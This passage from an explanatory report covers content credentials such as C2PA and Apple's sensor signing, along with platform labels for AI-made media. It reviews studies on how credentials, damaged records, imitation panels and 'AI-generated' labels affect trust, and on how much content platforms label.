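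Current phones do better because they can detect tampering and report whether the expected program is running. For cameras, Young and colleagues recommend a secure chip and certificates that record how well the device protects its key. They also want checking tools to show when the security level is low, though there is no agreed way to do this yet.

Apple chose a different design for the iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA's system adds its record after capture, so a fault anywhere in the editing chain can corrupt it without the viewer knowing. In Apple's optional Reference Image mode, the camera sensor signs the raw picture before it leaves the hardware. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes what happens next:

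1. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and the phone stores everything as a "digital negative".
2. If the photographer wants a version to share, Apple's servers check the signatures and turn the negative into a viewable picture with minimal processing.
3. Apple signs the result with the same signature for every user, so the picture doesn't identify the photographer.

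The photographer can still edit the ordinary photo, and anything erased from it remains in the Reference Image. If a sensor's pictures stop looking like they came from a real Apple sensor, Apple can revoke all of them.

This design removes the editing software from the chain, but viewers have to trust Apple instead. It also may not stop someone from photographing a fake on a screen, as developers objected in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory notes that the company's technical paper doesn't specify whether Apple's fraud checks look for this trick. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this with a check that the subject was three-dimensional, not a flat image on a screen.

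### Lost records and misleading labels

Credentials are easy to lose. A social media site may resize or compress each upload, and the new copy often has no manifest. LinkedIn shows the pin, but the copy of the image it displays has no credential, so readers can't check that copy elsewhere. Young and colleagues also list deliberate removal as a possible attack.

C2PA's "durable" credentials let a checking tool find a manifest that has been lost from a picture. The signer stores a copy of the manifest online and links it to the picture in a way that survives resizing. One method is an invisible watermark containing an identifier, and another is a fingerprint, a code that stays nearly the same after small changes to the picture.

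Finding the manifest does not restore the proof. If a site has compressed Lena's picture, the hash in the recovered manifest no longer matches the file. Dana can compare the two pictures by eye, but her software can't rule out a small alteration. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Twenty gave high confidence, and the hash matched in all twenty. The researchers also assumed that the software had created and signed the file in a secure data centre.

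An accurate record can mislead people too. Suppose Northfield Bank's defenders want Lena's picture to look fake. They use an AI editing tool to change one paving stone, and the tool correctly signs a statement that AI modified the picture. If a site shortens this to "AI-generated", the genuine picture will look fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. They suggest showing the original picture and marking the area that changed, so Dana can see the queue was already there.

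Most people may never open a display that detailed, just as few Chrome users opened the site information panel.

Ordinary photo metadata, such as the date a camera writes into a file, is also a risk because anyone can edit it. If a site shows an altered date beside signed information, people can mistake a years-old picture of a queue for a current one.

### What a missing credential tells a viewer

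IPTC hopes that one day the absence of a credential will be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. Whether it can depends on how many genuine pictures have one. Suppose 1% of pictures are fake, no fake has a credential, and a share f of genuine pictures does. The chance that a picture without a credential is fake is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − f))

The table applies this to 100,000 pictures, 1,000 of them fake.

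| Genuine pictures with a credential (f) | Genuine pictures without one | Fakes without one | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94,050 | 1,000 | 1.05% |
| 50% | 49,500 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 95% | 4,950 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 99% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99 | 1,000 | 91% |

At 5% coverage, a missing credential should barely raise Dana's estimate of the chance that a picture is fake, which was already 1%. Even at 95%, someone who rejected every picture without a credential would reject about five genuine pictures for each fake. Most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points of coverage, which are likely to be the hardest to reach.

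The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The share of fakes.** If 10% of pictures were fake, 95% coverage would give 69% instead of 17%.
- **Credentials reach the viewer.** If 95% of genuine pictures had a credential but sites removed half of them, f would be 47.5% and the chance only 1.9%.
- **No fake has a credential.** Many AI tools do sign their images, but as AI-made, so the calculation counts only credentials that name a camera or publisher. Nikon's case shows that a fake can sometimes get one of those too.

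Forged credentials do the most damage when few genuine pictures have credentials. If 1% of fakes had a credential naming a camera, seeing one would multiply the odds that a picture was genuine by 5 when 5% of genuine pictures had one, and by 95 when 95% did.

Dana can learn more from a missing credential if she knows that a particular publisher signs everything. If the Harbour Post signed 99.9% of its pictures, an unsigned one on a page with the Post's name would be suspicious, even if hardly anyone else used credentials. The same holds for a bank that always shows its verified logo in email. But one of the Post's pictures may also have lost its credential when a reader honestly reposted it.

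People may start to distrust pictures without credentials long before credentials are common enough to justify it. Young and colleagues expect readers to grow more sceptical of these pictures as they see more pictures with credentials. They worry about people who record human rights abuses without access to tools that add credentials. Kaye and Dixon likewise warn that a missing credential can lower trust.

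### Who uses content credentials

Estimates of f for all pictures in circulation are hard to find. Companies publish lists of products and members instead. IPTC counted more than 400 C2PA members outside the steering committee in July 2026, and Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* refers to more than 6,000 members and affiliates that support credentials. Neither number measures how many pictures are signed.

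| Group | Examples | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Some models from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony | Leica and Nikon used older versions of the standard, and Canon's system is for news organisations |
| Phones | Google Pixel, Samsung Galaxy S25, iPhone 18 Pro | Samsung signs only pictures edited with AI, and Apple uses its own system |
| Publishers | France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast | Few other newsrooms do so publicly |
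| AI companies | OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft | These credentials mark AI-made images, not genuine ones |
| Social media | LinkedIn shows the pin, and TikTok reads credentials on upload | TikTok uses them to label AI-made content |

In December 2026 Sony opened its camera signing to individual photographers, who need a licence (Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*). The signing covers still pictures but not video. Apple's system launched with restrictions in China and the EU, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026).

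The largest published number is TikTok's count of over 3 billion items labelled as AI-generated, which C2PA (2026) announced in July when TikTok joined its steering committee. The count combines credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own labels, so the share due to credentials is unknown. Labelling AI-made items also doesn't raise f, which depends on genuine pictures.

Newsrooms face practical obstacles to using content credentials. The certificate for an identity assertion costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year, but IPTC expects most of the expense to come from adapting a newsroom's systems, which may strip metadata or create unsigned copies in other sizes. IPTC knew of only one commercial signing tool, out of seven on its list, with built-in support for the method it recommends. Participants at a June 2026 workshop also found the standard difficult to use in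 practice, according to Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*. In *Content Credentials*, Wersényi and Koech (2026) found only a few devices and applications available.

New laws may increase coverage. The EU and California now require some companies to attach provenance data, and many will probably use C2PA's standard to comply, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*. According to Young and colleagues, California will also require large platforms to keep and display this data where technically feasible, starting in January 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to give users the option to add it, starting in January 2028. Because owners can leave the option off and older phones will stay in use for years, the law alone is unlikely to bring coverage close to 99%.

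## Do content credentials change what people believe?

Content credentials can change what people believe, but they sometimes make those beliefs less accurate. In experiments, complete provenance records made readers trust news outlets slightly more and doubt doctored pictures, but damaged records made them doubt genuine pictures. Few sites display credentials yet, so most of the evidence comes from mock-ups. No published experiment seems to have tested whether credentials help people spot an impostor.

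### Records in a mock social media feed

In the most detailed experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), 595 people in the US and the UK viewed nine posts in a copy of a Twitter feed, seven with an image and two with a video. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it. Most of the claims came from the fact-checking site Snopes, so the researchers knew which were true.

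Participants rated the same posts again, this time with a small icon on each image or video. Clicking the icon opened a panel that named the file's signer and listed the edits.

The panel helped most with composites, which are pictures made by combining two or more others. Belief in the false claims about them fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. The panel displayed the original pictures, so people could see what the forger had combined.

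This was a best case because the researchers wrote every record themselves, based on what Snopes had uncovered, and made up plausible signers. Each record therefore listed the forger's edits accurately, but a real forger could delete the record and leave no panel to open.

The records helped less with genuine pictures that had misleading captions. One item paired a real photograph of a meteor above a volcano with the claim that the meteor had fallen in, although it probably landed about 10 kilometres away. For the unaltered pictures on lifestyle topics, belief in the claims rose by 0.21 points after people saw the records, but on average people came no closer to the truth, so some of the extra belief must have gone to a false claim.

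Every participant saw the plain feed first, and no group rated the posts twice without credentials. Some of the change between rounds could therefore come from participants taking a second look or guessing what the researchers wanted.

### Damaged records and honest pictures

The comparison between intact and damaged records is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned. About half saw only intact records. The rest saw some posts marked "incomplete", which means someone edited the file without updating its record, or "invalid", which suggests tampering with the record.

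The table shows how far people's ratings moved towards the truth between the two rounds, in points on the five-point scale. A minus sign means they moved away from it.

| Record | Posts with a true claim | Posts with a misleading claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, and so were all the others in the feed | +0.02 (unclear) | +0.30 |
| Intact, but others in the feed were damaged | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | +0.86 |
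| Invalid | −1.24 | +0.57 |

The 0.86 figure overstates how well the "incomplete" mark worked. It came from a composite picture, and people who saw the same picture with an intact record changed their ratings about as much. The mark lowered belief in an honest news article by 0.43 points compared with the same article with an intact record. The mark itself therefore had a measurable effect only on the honest article.

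The "invalid" mark did affect a misleading post. Compared with an intact record, it lowered belief by 0.54 points for a video with a misleading claim and by 1.16 points for an honest news article. If p is the share of marked posts that are misleading, the mark improves judgements on average only if

0.54p > 1.16(1 − p)

This means p must be above about 68%, a rough estimate because it depends on just two posts. But C2PA expects harmless edits to break signatures often until more software supports the standard, so most pictures with an invalid record could be honest. Hiding damaged records, as C2PA recommends in some cases, avoids this harm but also removes the warning.

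Feng and colleagues point out that someone could also damage provenance records on purpose. For example, Northfield Bank's defenders could repost Lena's genuine photograph of the queue with a broken record, and many readers would doubt the picture.

Participants seem to have read the marks as judgments of the pictures. One wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with "something more condemning of the information", and others asked for green, amber and red icons. They had confused authenticity with credibility, yet on average they rated their understanding of the panel at 4.11 out of 5. The researchers also tested four names for the record and three icon designs, and none made a reliable difference.

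C2PA paid for the study, and three of its five authors worked for members of C2PA's steering committee, two at Adobe and one at the BBC. The unfavourable findings are more convincing because the sponsor had reason to hope for a better result.

### Credentials and trust in news outlets

A larger experiment, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026), measured trust in whole news outlets instead of belief in single claims. It surveyed 6,114 adults in Norway, the UK and the US in late 2024. Each person saw previews of three articles from a widely trusted outlet in their own country and three from a less trusted one (BBC News and The Sun in the UK).

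The researchers randomly varied what appeared under the pictures:

- nothing
- the Content Credentials logo
- the logo and source details, such as the photographer, date and place
- a full panel that also described the edits and how the outlet had verified the picture

Participants then rated the outlet and its pictures from 1 to 7. The table shows the average gain over previews without credentials.

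| Rating | Logo only | Source details | Full panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clear the picture's origin and history were | 0.37 | 1.51 | 2.01 |
| Credibility of the outlet's pictures | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Trust in the outlet | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

People clearly noticed the extra information, but only part of its effect carried over to trust in the outlet. The full panel raised average trust from about 3.9 without credentials to about 4.4. In the US, the logo alone made no difference. On a real site, people often see only the logo unless they click.

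Less trusted outlets gained slightly more than trusted ones, by about 0.05 points for each added level of detail, or about 0.16 points over all three levels. That is small compared with the gap of about one point between the two kinds of outlet. The extra gain is desirable only if the less trusted outlets deserved more trust, which the experiment did not examine.

The experiment also did not test whether people can tell a real outlet from an impostor, because it included no fakes. The researchers used stock and editorial photographs from real articles and deliberately left out AI-generated images. Participants said they trusted these real outlets more when a panel appeared.

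Participants also couldn't check a signature, because they saw mock-ups of articles. Where a photograph's details weren't public, the researchers filled them in, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits throughout. The gain in trust therefore came from how the panel looked and the information it showed.

An impostor could draw the same panel on a fake Harbour Post page. If readers reacted to it the same way there, the fake would gain the same half point as the genuine newspaper. Average trust would rise and discernment would not change, as with the copied seal on fake bank pages. In the paper's ethics checklist, the researchers wrote that they envisioned no negative impact.

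Trattner and colleagues are more cautious about the size of the effect. They acknowledge that they made the panel prominent, which probably made it look more effective, and that news organisations have preferred smaller labels. Participants also saw only parts of articles and couldn't choose what to read. The researchers recommend testing the labels on active news sites.

### The BBC's two results

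The BBC has published two very different results on whether content credentials increase trust. *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024) reports that the broadcaster's quantitative research found a "primarily neutral" effect, with some increases. It also reports a live trial in which 83% of 1,200 readers said they trusted the media more after seeing its credentials, and 96% found the credentials useful.

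Much of the gap comes from how the BBC ran the trial. *Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, describes how BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, signed pictures and videos from members of the public along with notes on how it had checked them. Readers could open the notes from a drop-down menu, and the BBC asked those who did whether this affected their trust.

The 83% figure covers only people who noticed the menu, opened it and chose to answer questions. The trial had no comparison group, and participants judged for themselves how much their trust had changed. Monday and Strappelli call the trial limited and its participants self-selecting.

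Besides provenance, the notes explained how journalists had compared a picture with other sources, the location and the weather. These checks provide evidence about whether the picture shows what the caption says. Even if the trial did raise trust, the explanation may have mattered more than the signed record.

The neutral result is a better guide to the average reader, but neither publication gives its sample size or margin of error, so we can't tell how large an effect the research could have missed. The BBC's later *Origin media provenance summit* (2024), an account of an industry meeting, is more positive, saying the audience research showed that provenance data makes a difference to trust.

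The research also found that, without credentials, people trusted pictures from members of the public most, then stock images, then the BBC's editorial images, but with credentials they trusted all three equally. Monday and Strappelli call this an "equaliser", but they don't say whether trust rose for some types or fell for others. Equal trust is an improvement only if the three types were equally reliable.

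Studies differ on who responds most to content credentials. The BBC reported increased trust in its news among people who don't use the BBC. In Trattner and colleagues' larger experiment, credentials improved ratings of an outlet's pictures slightly more among its regular users.

Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of credentials on a live site. The BBC's trial came closest, but it didn't hide the menu from a random group of readers, and the published accounts don't include how many of the people who could open the menu did so.

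### How many people open the record

Only one click rate seems to have been published, and it comes from a prototype. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues (2025) asked 202 people in the UK and the US to choose and read articles on a mock news site. One group saw no labels, one saw a simplified C2PA label, and two saw an "Image Trust Score", a letter grade modelled on those on some food packaging, with one group seeing it in colour and the other in black and white.

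Few people clicked for an explanation (4% for the C2PA label, 2% for the colour score and 6% for the black-and-white one). The study used only computer screens and had about 50 people per group, so these figures are rough.

If 4% of BBC readers opened the drop-down menu, and their views matched those of the 1,200 who answered the questions, only about three in every 100 readers would say they trusted the media more. This is compatible with a neutral result for the whole audience.

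The labels did not change which articles people chose, and they didn't reliably change trust in the pictures, which averaged 4.81 out of 7 without a label and 4.93 with the C2PA label. They did raise trust in the articles, even though the labels applied only to the pictures. Of the people who saw a label, 44% said it showed how trustworthy the article was.

The real confusion was probably greater, because the researchers also counted "how trustworthy the image is" as a correct reading, which is more than a signed record can show. A label that increases trust in the article around it is especially useful to an impostor, because a genuine signed photograph could make a false story more convincing.

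LeeYouk and Karahalios showed 15 people nine posts about the conflict between the US and Iran, with varying amounts of information from the posts' creators about how they had used AI. Viewers consulted this information, but valuing it did not consistently lead them to trust what the pictures showed. The study was small and the creators' statements were unsigned, but the viewers' response makes sense, because an honest account of how someone made a picture is not evidence that the event happened.

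### Imitation credentials

A signature is hard to forge, but the panel that shows the verification result is just text and graphics. C2PA's advice on where to place the icon doesn't help on a site that an impostor controls.

C2PA owns the icon as a trademark. According to its guidance, the icon's resemblance to symbols such as the copyright sign gives it "a level of trust and authority". Like Northfield's logo, the icon is a conventional signal.

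In an invented example, Dana visits a fake Harbour Post page that shows a picture of a Northfield branch on fire. Below the picture are the icon, the words "Signed by the Harbour Post" and a link for checking the file. The link leads to another page made by the impostor, which shows a green tick.

The panel in the BBC's trial linked to an independent website that checked the file, but Dana would be safe there only if she knew the website's address.

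A participant's comment in Feng and colleagues' mock Twitter feed study suggests that such a page could work. The participant wrote that seeing reputable news organisations named as the source had greatly helped in deciding whether pictures were real, but the researchers had typed in those names. The name in the panel worked as a copied trust signal, just as a friend's name in the sender line did in the Indiana phishing experiment.

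Public education could increase the risk from copied icons. C2PA recommends short introductions and pop-up explanations to teach people what the icon means. Feng and colleagues gave participants an illustrated overview before the second round of their experiment, and a few said they wouldn't have noticed the icon without it. People who have learned to look for the icon are better protected when their browser or phone displays it after a real check, but they also find a copy more convincing on a page that an impostor controls.

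No experiment seems to have tested fake news pages with imitation credentials. In the nearest test, *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 Americans listened to 20 speech clips and marked any parts that sounded artificial. Five clips were genuine, five were entirely synthetic and ten mixed the two. Each time someone heard a clip, it had a 50% chance of appearing with the words "This originates from a verified source", whether or not the speech was real.

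The false assurance had no reliable effect on how much synthetic speech people caught. They caught about 3 percentage points less of it when the label was there, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The label may have had no effect, but because people caught only 19% of the synthetic speech overall, it may also have reduced detection by more than a third.

Detection was also too poor for the label to reduce it much. Participants marked only 8% of the speech in the fully synthetic clips as fake, and the group as a whole never classified one of these clips correctly. People spent an average of 32 seconds less on clips with the label, which may mean the label made them less careful. However, the instructions told everyone to listen for fakes, which Erscoi and Kinnunen think probably weakened the label's effect. Someone who gets an unexpected call from "Northfield Bank" would have no such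 warning.

People may not notice a wrong label on a picture. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment with labels for human-made and AI-made faces. The researchers found no clear sign that viewers could tell a face's true origin, and they argue that publishing how often labels are wrong may matter more than improving their wording. An error rate would help readers judge labels from an honest system, but it would not cover a fake panel drawn by an impostor.

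## Do platform labels on AI-made content change belief or behaviour?

Labels make people believe AI-made pictures slightly less, but there is little evidence that they change behaviour, and they miss most impersonation. They require less effort from readers than content credentials do. The platform looks for signals that an AI tool left in the file, or relies on the poster to declare the use of AI, then shows a notice such as "AI-generated" on the post. Unlike a padlock or a verified badge, the notice usually works as a warning, even when the platform means it only as information.

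### "AI-generated" and "misleading"

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how an item was made, while a harm label, such as "misleading" or "false", warns that the item may deceive. An AI-made picture of a dragon needs only a process label, and a genuine photograph of an old flood posted as today's news needs only a harm label.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post with an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, such as one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. A randomly chosen group saw the post without a label, and the others saw it with a small banner under the picture. Participants said how likely they would be to share the post, completed some unrelated tasks, and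 then rated how much they believed its claim.

The table shows the first experiment's results in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary between people. A fall of 0.14 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about 44th out of 100, where 1st is the least convinced.

| Label | Belief in the claim | Stated likelihood of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | −0.04 (unclear) |
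| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | Lower |
| "False" | −0.23 | Lower |

In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI use and warned that the picture could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The plain "AI-Generated" label again had no clear effect on sharing (−0.07).

The sharing result matters because platforms mostly use wording like the plain label's, but it is uncertain. The margin of error in each experiment was about 0.11. Pooling the two gives a fall in sharing of roughly 0.06 with a margin of 0.08, which is compatible with no effect and with one nearly as large as the effect on belief. The experiments also measured only what participants said they would do.

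Every post in these experiments was misleading, so the results can't show whether labels help people tell true posts from false ones. On average, participants said every label, including the plain "AI-Generated" one, helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. People seem to read a label about how content was made partly as a warning about harm, just as they take a padlock on a website as a sign that the site is safe.

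### True claims with AI-made pictures

Confusion about what a label means can make readers doubt accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that American and British readers doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on text with a probability sample of UK adults, which represents the population better than the paid volunteers in most of these studies. The label again lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects.

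*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on pictures by showing 24 posts to 1,354 people, half in the US and half in the EU. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-made and human-made pictures in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI-made picture labelled, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

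| Post | What labels did to belief in the claim | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made picture | Fell from 17.9% to 15.1% | Better |
| True claim, AI-made picture | Fell | Worse |
| False claim, human-made picture | Rose | Worse |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change | None |

The improvement in the first row means labels stopped 28 people in every 1,000 from believing a false claim, but the change in the third row cancels this out. Overall, people believed 28% of the false claims with or without labels, while belief in the true claims fell from 43% without labels to 41% with them. Discernment therefore fell from 15 points to 13. The researchers' measure of sensitivity also fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.046).

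These figures also imply that people who saw no labels believed roughly 38% of the false claims paired with human-made pictures, about twice the rate for AI-made ones. The posts differed in other ways, so the type of picture may not be the cause. Still, the false claims people believed most often in this experiment came with human-made pictures, which an AI label would not mark.

Participants whose labels included errors believed claims with AI-made pictures more often than participants who saw correct labels, whether or not the claims were true. They seem to have taken a missing label as reassurance. This part of the experiment is less realistic because the researchers found too few real examples of AI-made pictures with true captions and had to write the captions themselves.

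Still, 76% of the people who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms. As with verified logos in email, people's approval of a mark is weak evidence that it protects them.

### Do labels raise trust in unlabelled pictures?

The implied authenticity effect is a rise in trust in unlabelled items caused by seeing labels on others. The idea comes from fact-checking research. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unmarked ones slightly more.

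The effect also appeared with AI labels, though it was small. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, a 2026 conference paper, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan asked 877 German Instagram users whether the events in twelve posts had really happened. Six posts had AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and six had real news photographs. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, were labelled "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

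| Pictures | Change in perceived authenticity (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| Labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled pictures | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled real photographs | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI pictures | +0.011 (unclear) |

The labels lowered trust by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, and trust in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). The process label and the harm label worked equally well, perhaps because both had small print stating that AI had generated the media.

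In the last two rows, most of the extra trust went to real photographs, where it was warranted, so the effect looks less harmful than its name suggests. However, the study was too small to establish that the two rows differ. The result fits the mislabelling experiment if the captions are taken into account, because extra trust in a real photograph is useful only when its caption is true. All the real photographs in the German study showed events that had happened, whereas half the human-made pictures in the other experiment came with false claims.

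The German participants were 31 years old on average and rated their internet skills highly, so the result may not hold for older or less experienced users. Pawelczyk and colleagues also suggest a remedy from fact-checking research, where adding a "Verified" mark to true headlines removed the extra trust in unmarked ones because people no longer had to guess what a missing warning meant. The German study did not test such a mark, and on a real platform it would work only if impostors couldn't copy it.

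### People who know a video is fake

A label could fail even when people notice, understand and believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seems to admit taking a bribe. They filmed an actor and also made a deepfake by swapping in another actor's face. Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, while others read a specific warning that this video was one.

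The table shows what share of the 275 participants in the second experiment judged Carter guilty because of what they saw in the video.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Incriminating words drowned out | 10.4% | – | – |

The specific warning cut the deepfake's influence by 39 points, but that influence remained far above the figure in the last row. Some participants may have doubted the warning, but across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of those who said they knew the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty.

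The second row shows that falsely warning people that the real video was a deepfake lowered its influence by 24 points. A guilty official could therefore gain from calling genuine footage fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. The general warning did not persuade people that either video was fake, but it made them less willing to rely on both, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings.

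Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the percentages are rough. Participants also may not have been gullible. Carter is fictional in every version, and they may have called him guilty the way film viewers call a character guilty while knowing that an actor plays him. The researchers accept that they can't rule out this explanation.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), the larger follow-up, used a different story. In its first experiment, 1,250 people in the UK read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman accuses a local politician of being the driver. The warning lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but not to the level of people who had seen no video. Viewers believed the video slightly more when the woman had an Indian accent, although the researchers had expected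 the accent to make her less credible to British viewers and the warning more effective. The warning worked equally well for both accents.

The warning described the video's content as only "likely to be false", so some of the remaining suspicion may be reasonable. The more important gap for impersonation is that both teams asked people to judge someone's guilt. Neither tested whether a person who had read a warning would still send money when a fake manager or relative asked for it.

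### Labels that explain more

Several 2026 projects try to improve on the plain label by giving readers more information. In LeeYouk and Karahalios' prototype, creators state what they used AI for and why, and viewers can blur the AI-made parts of a picture. This might appeal to creators like one in an early interview, who had used AI to make magazine pictures fit a layout but hadn't disclosed it, fearing that people would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that this fear was realistic.

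In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the label on AI-written text with an indicator of how many claims had support from reliable sources. Without any signal, the 81 participants rated fabricated summaries about as highly as true ones (6.28 and 5.78). With the indicator, true summaries scored 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones.

That gap shows what a perfect indicator could do, because the researchers set it to be right every time. They also tested the automatic version on 200 AI-written answers. It gave a sound answer a better score than a fabricated one about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so readers would have little reason to trust it as much as a perfect one.

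People also divide their attention between the label and the picture. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, 30 people looked at labelled faces in more, shorter glances than at unlabelled ones, but not for longer overall.

### Evidence from real platforms

There is much less evidence about behaviour outside surveys. The largest comparison of labelled and unlabelled videos is a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), based on more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos with AI-related hashtags. Labelled TikTok videos had a higher median number of views than unlabelled ones. Other differences in views, likes, comments and shares were statistically significant but negligible in size, as often happens with thousands of videos.

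The comparison doesn't show that labels attract viewers, for several reasons:

- Creators add most of TikTok's labels themselves. Those who follow the rules may also be more experienced or have larger audiences.
- Popularity could come first, if a creator adds a label after a video has drawn attention.
- Every video had an AI-related hashtag, so people watching the unlabelled ones could also learn that AI was involved.
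- YouTube put most of its labels in the expanded description, where few viewers would see them.

By contrast, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 studies in which engagement fell for posts with AI labels. A platform could resolve the disagreement by running a randomised test like Chrome's.

China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, gave researchers another chance to measure what labels do. They could compare sharing or reported fraud before and after that date, preferably against the same figures from a country that made no such change. Such comparisons are hard to find in published work, as are randomised tests on Chinese platforms.

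### How often do labels appear?

Platforms still miss many AI-made items. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files to four platforms and checked for automatic labels a day later. Fifteen of the files contained standard signals that software can read, which made the test easy for the platforms.

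The table sets their results beside an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which used files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Labelled, September 2026 | Labelled, Indicator's test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | about 50% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | about a third |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | not tested |
| All four | 36 of 59 (61%) | – |

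Instagram seems to have improved greatly, but the two tests used different files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. All four platforms labelled the files from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of OpenAI's files, even though those files contained four kinds of signal.

When the researchers downloaded their own posts, they found that the platforms had also removed most of the original signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the file. If someone saves an AI-made video from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may therefore have much less to detect.

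Real posts were labelled less often than the test files. The researchers collected 10,722 posts, using search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" as well as words about AI, and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 found through the political and crisis words, they identified 43 deepfakes, defined under EU guidelines as realistic fabricated scenes that could pass for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, the true share could be from about 20% to 48%. The researchers counted only clear cases, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

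A label also has to be visible. On Instagram, 60% of the labels appeared on the post itself, compared with 82% on YouTube. Users had to open the description to find the rest.

Partial coverage can do harm if the implied authenticity effect outweighs the direct one. The German experiment allows a rough estimate of when that happens. On a scale of 0 to 100, a label lowered trust in a picture by about 9.2 points and raised trust in unlabelled pictures by 1.9. If platforms label a share L of AI-made pictures, average trust in all AI-made pictures changes by

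−9.2L + 1.9(1 − L)

| AI-made pictures with a label (L) | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 |
| 17% | 0 |
| 33% | −1.8 |
| 61% | −4.9 |
| 100% | −9.2 |

At the coverage that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes, labels would still do slightly more good than harm. The break-even coverage rises to about 25% if the effect on unlabelled pictures is at the top of its confidence interval, and falls to about 11% if the smaller estimate for unlabelled AI pictures is right. This calculation assumes that people notice labels as often as they did in the experiment, and that the effect on unlabelled pictures stays the same however many labels people see. It also leaves out false claims with genuine photographs, which the mislabelling experiment suggests people would believe more.

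### Labelling laws

The law increasingly requires AI labels, though rarely from the platform that shows the item. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required makers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output, and users who create deepfakes to disclose them visibly. People acting privately are exempt, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labels only as one measure that very large platforms can take against serious risks. China requires both visible notices and hidden metadata on AI-made text, audio, pictures and video, and penalises removing a label or putting one on human-made content. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in September 2024, requires the AI companies it covers to embed hidden marks and offer users a visible one. The state's duties for large platforms start in January 2027.

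### Impersonation without AI

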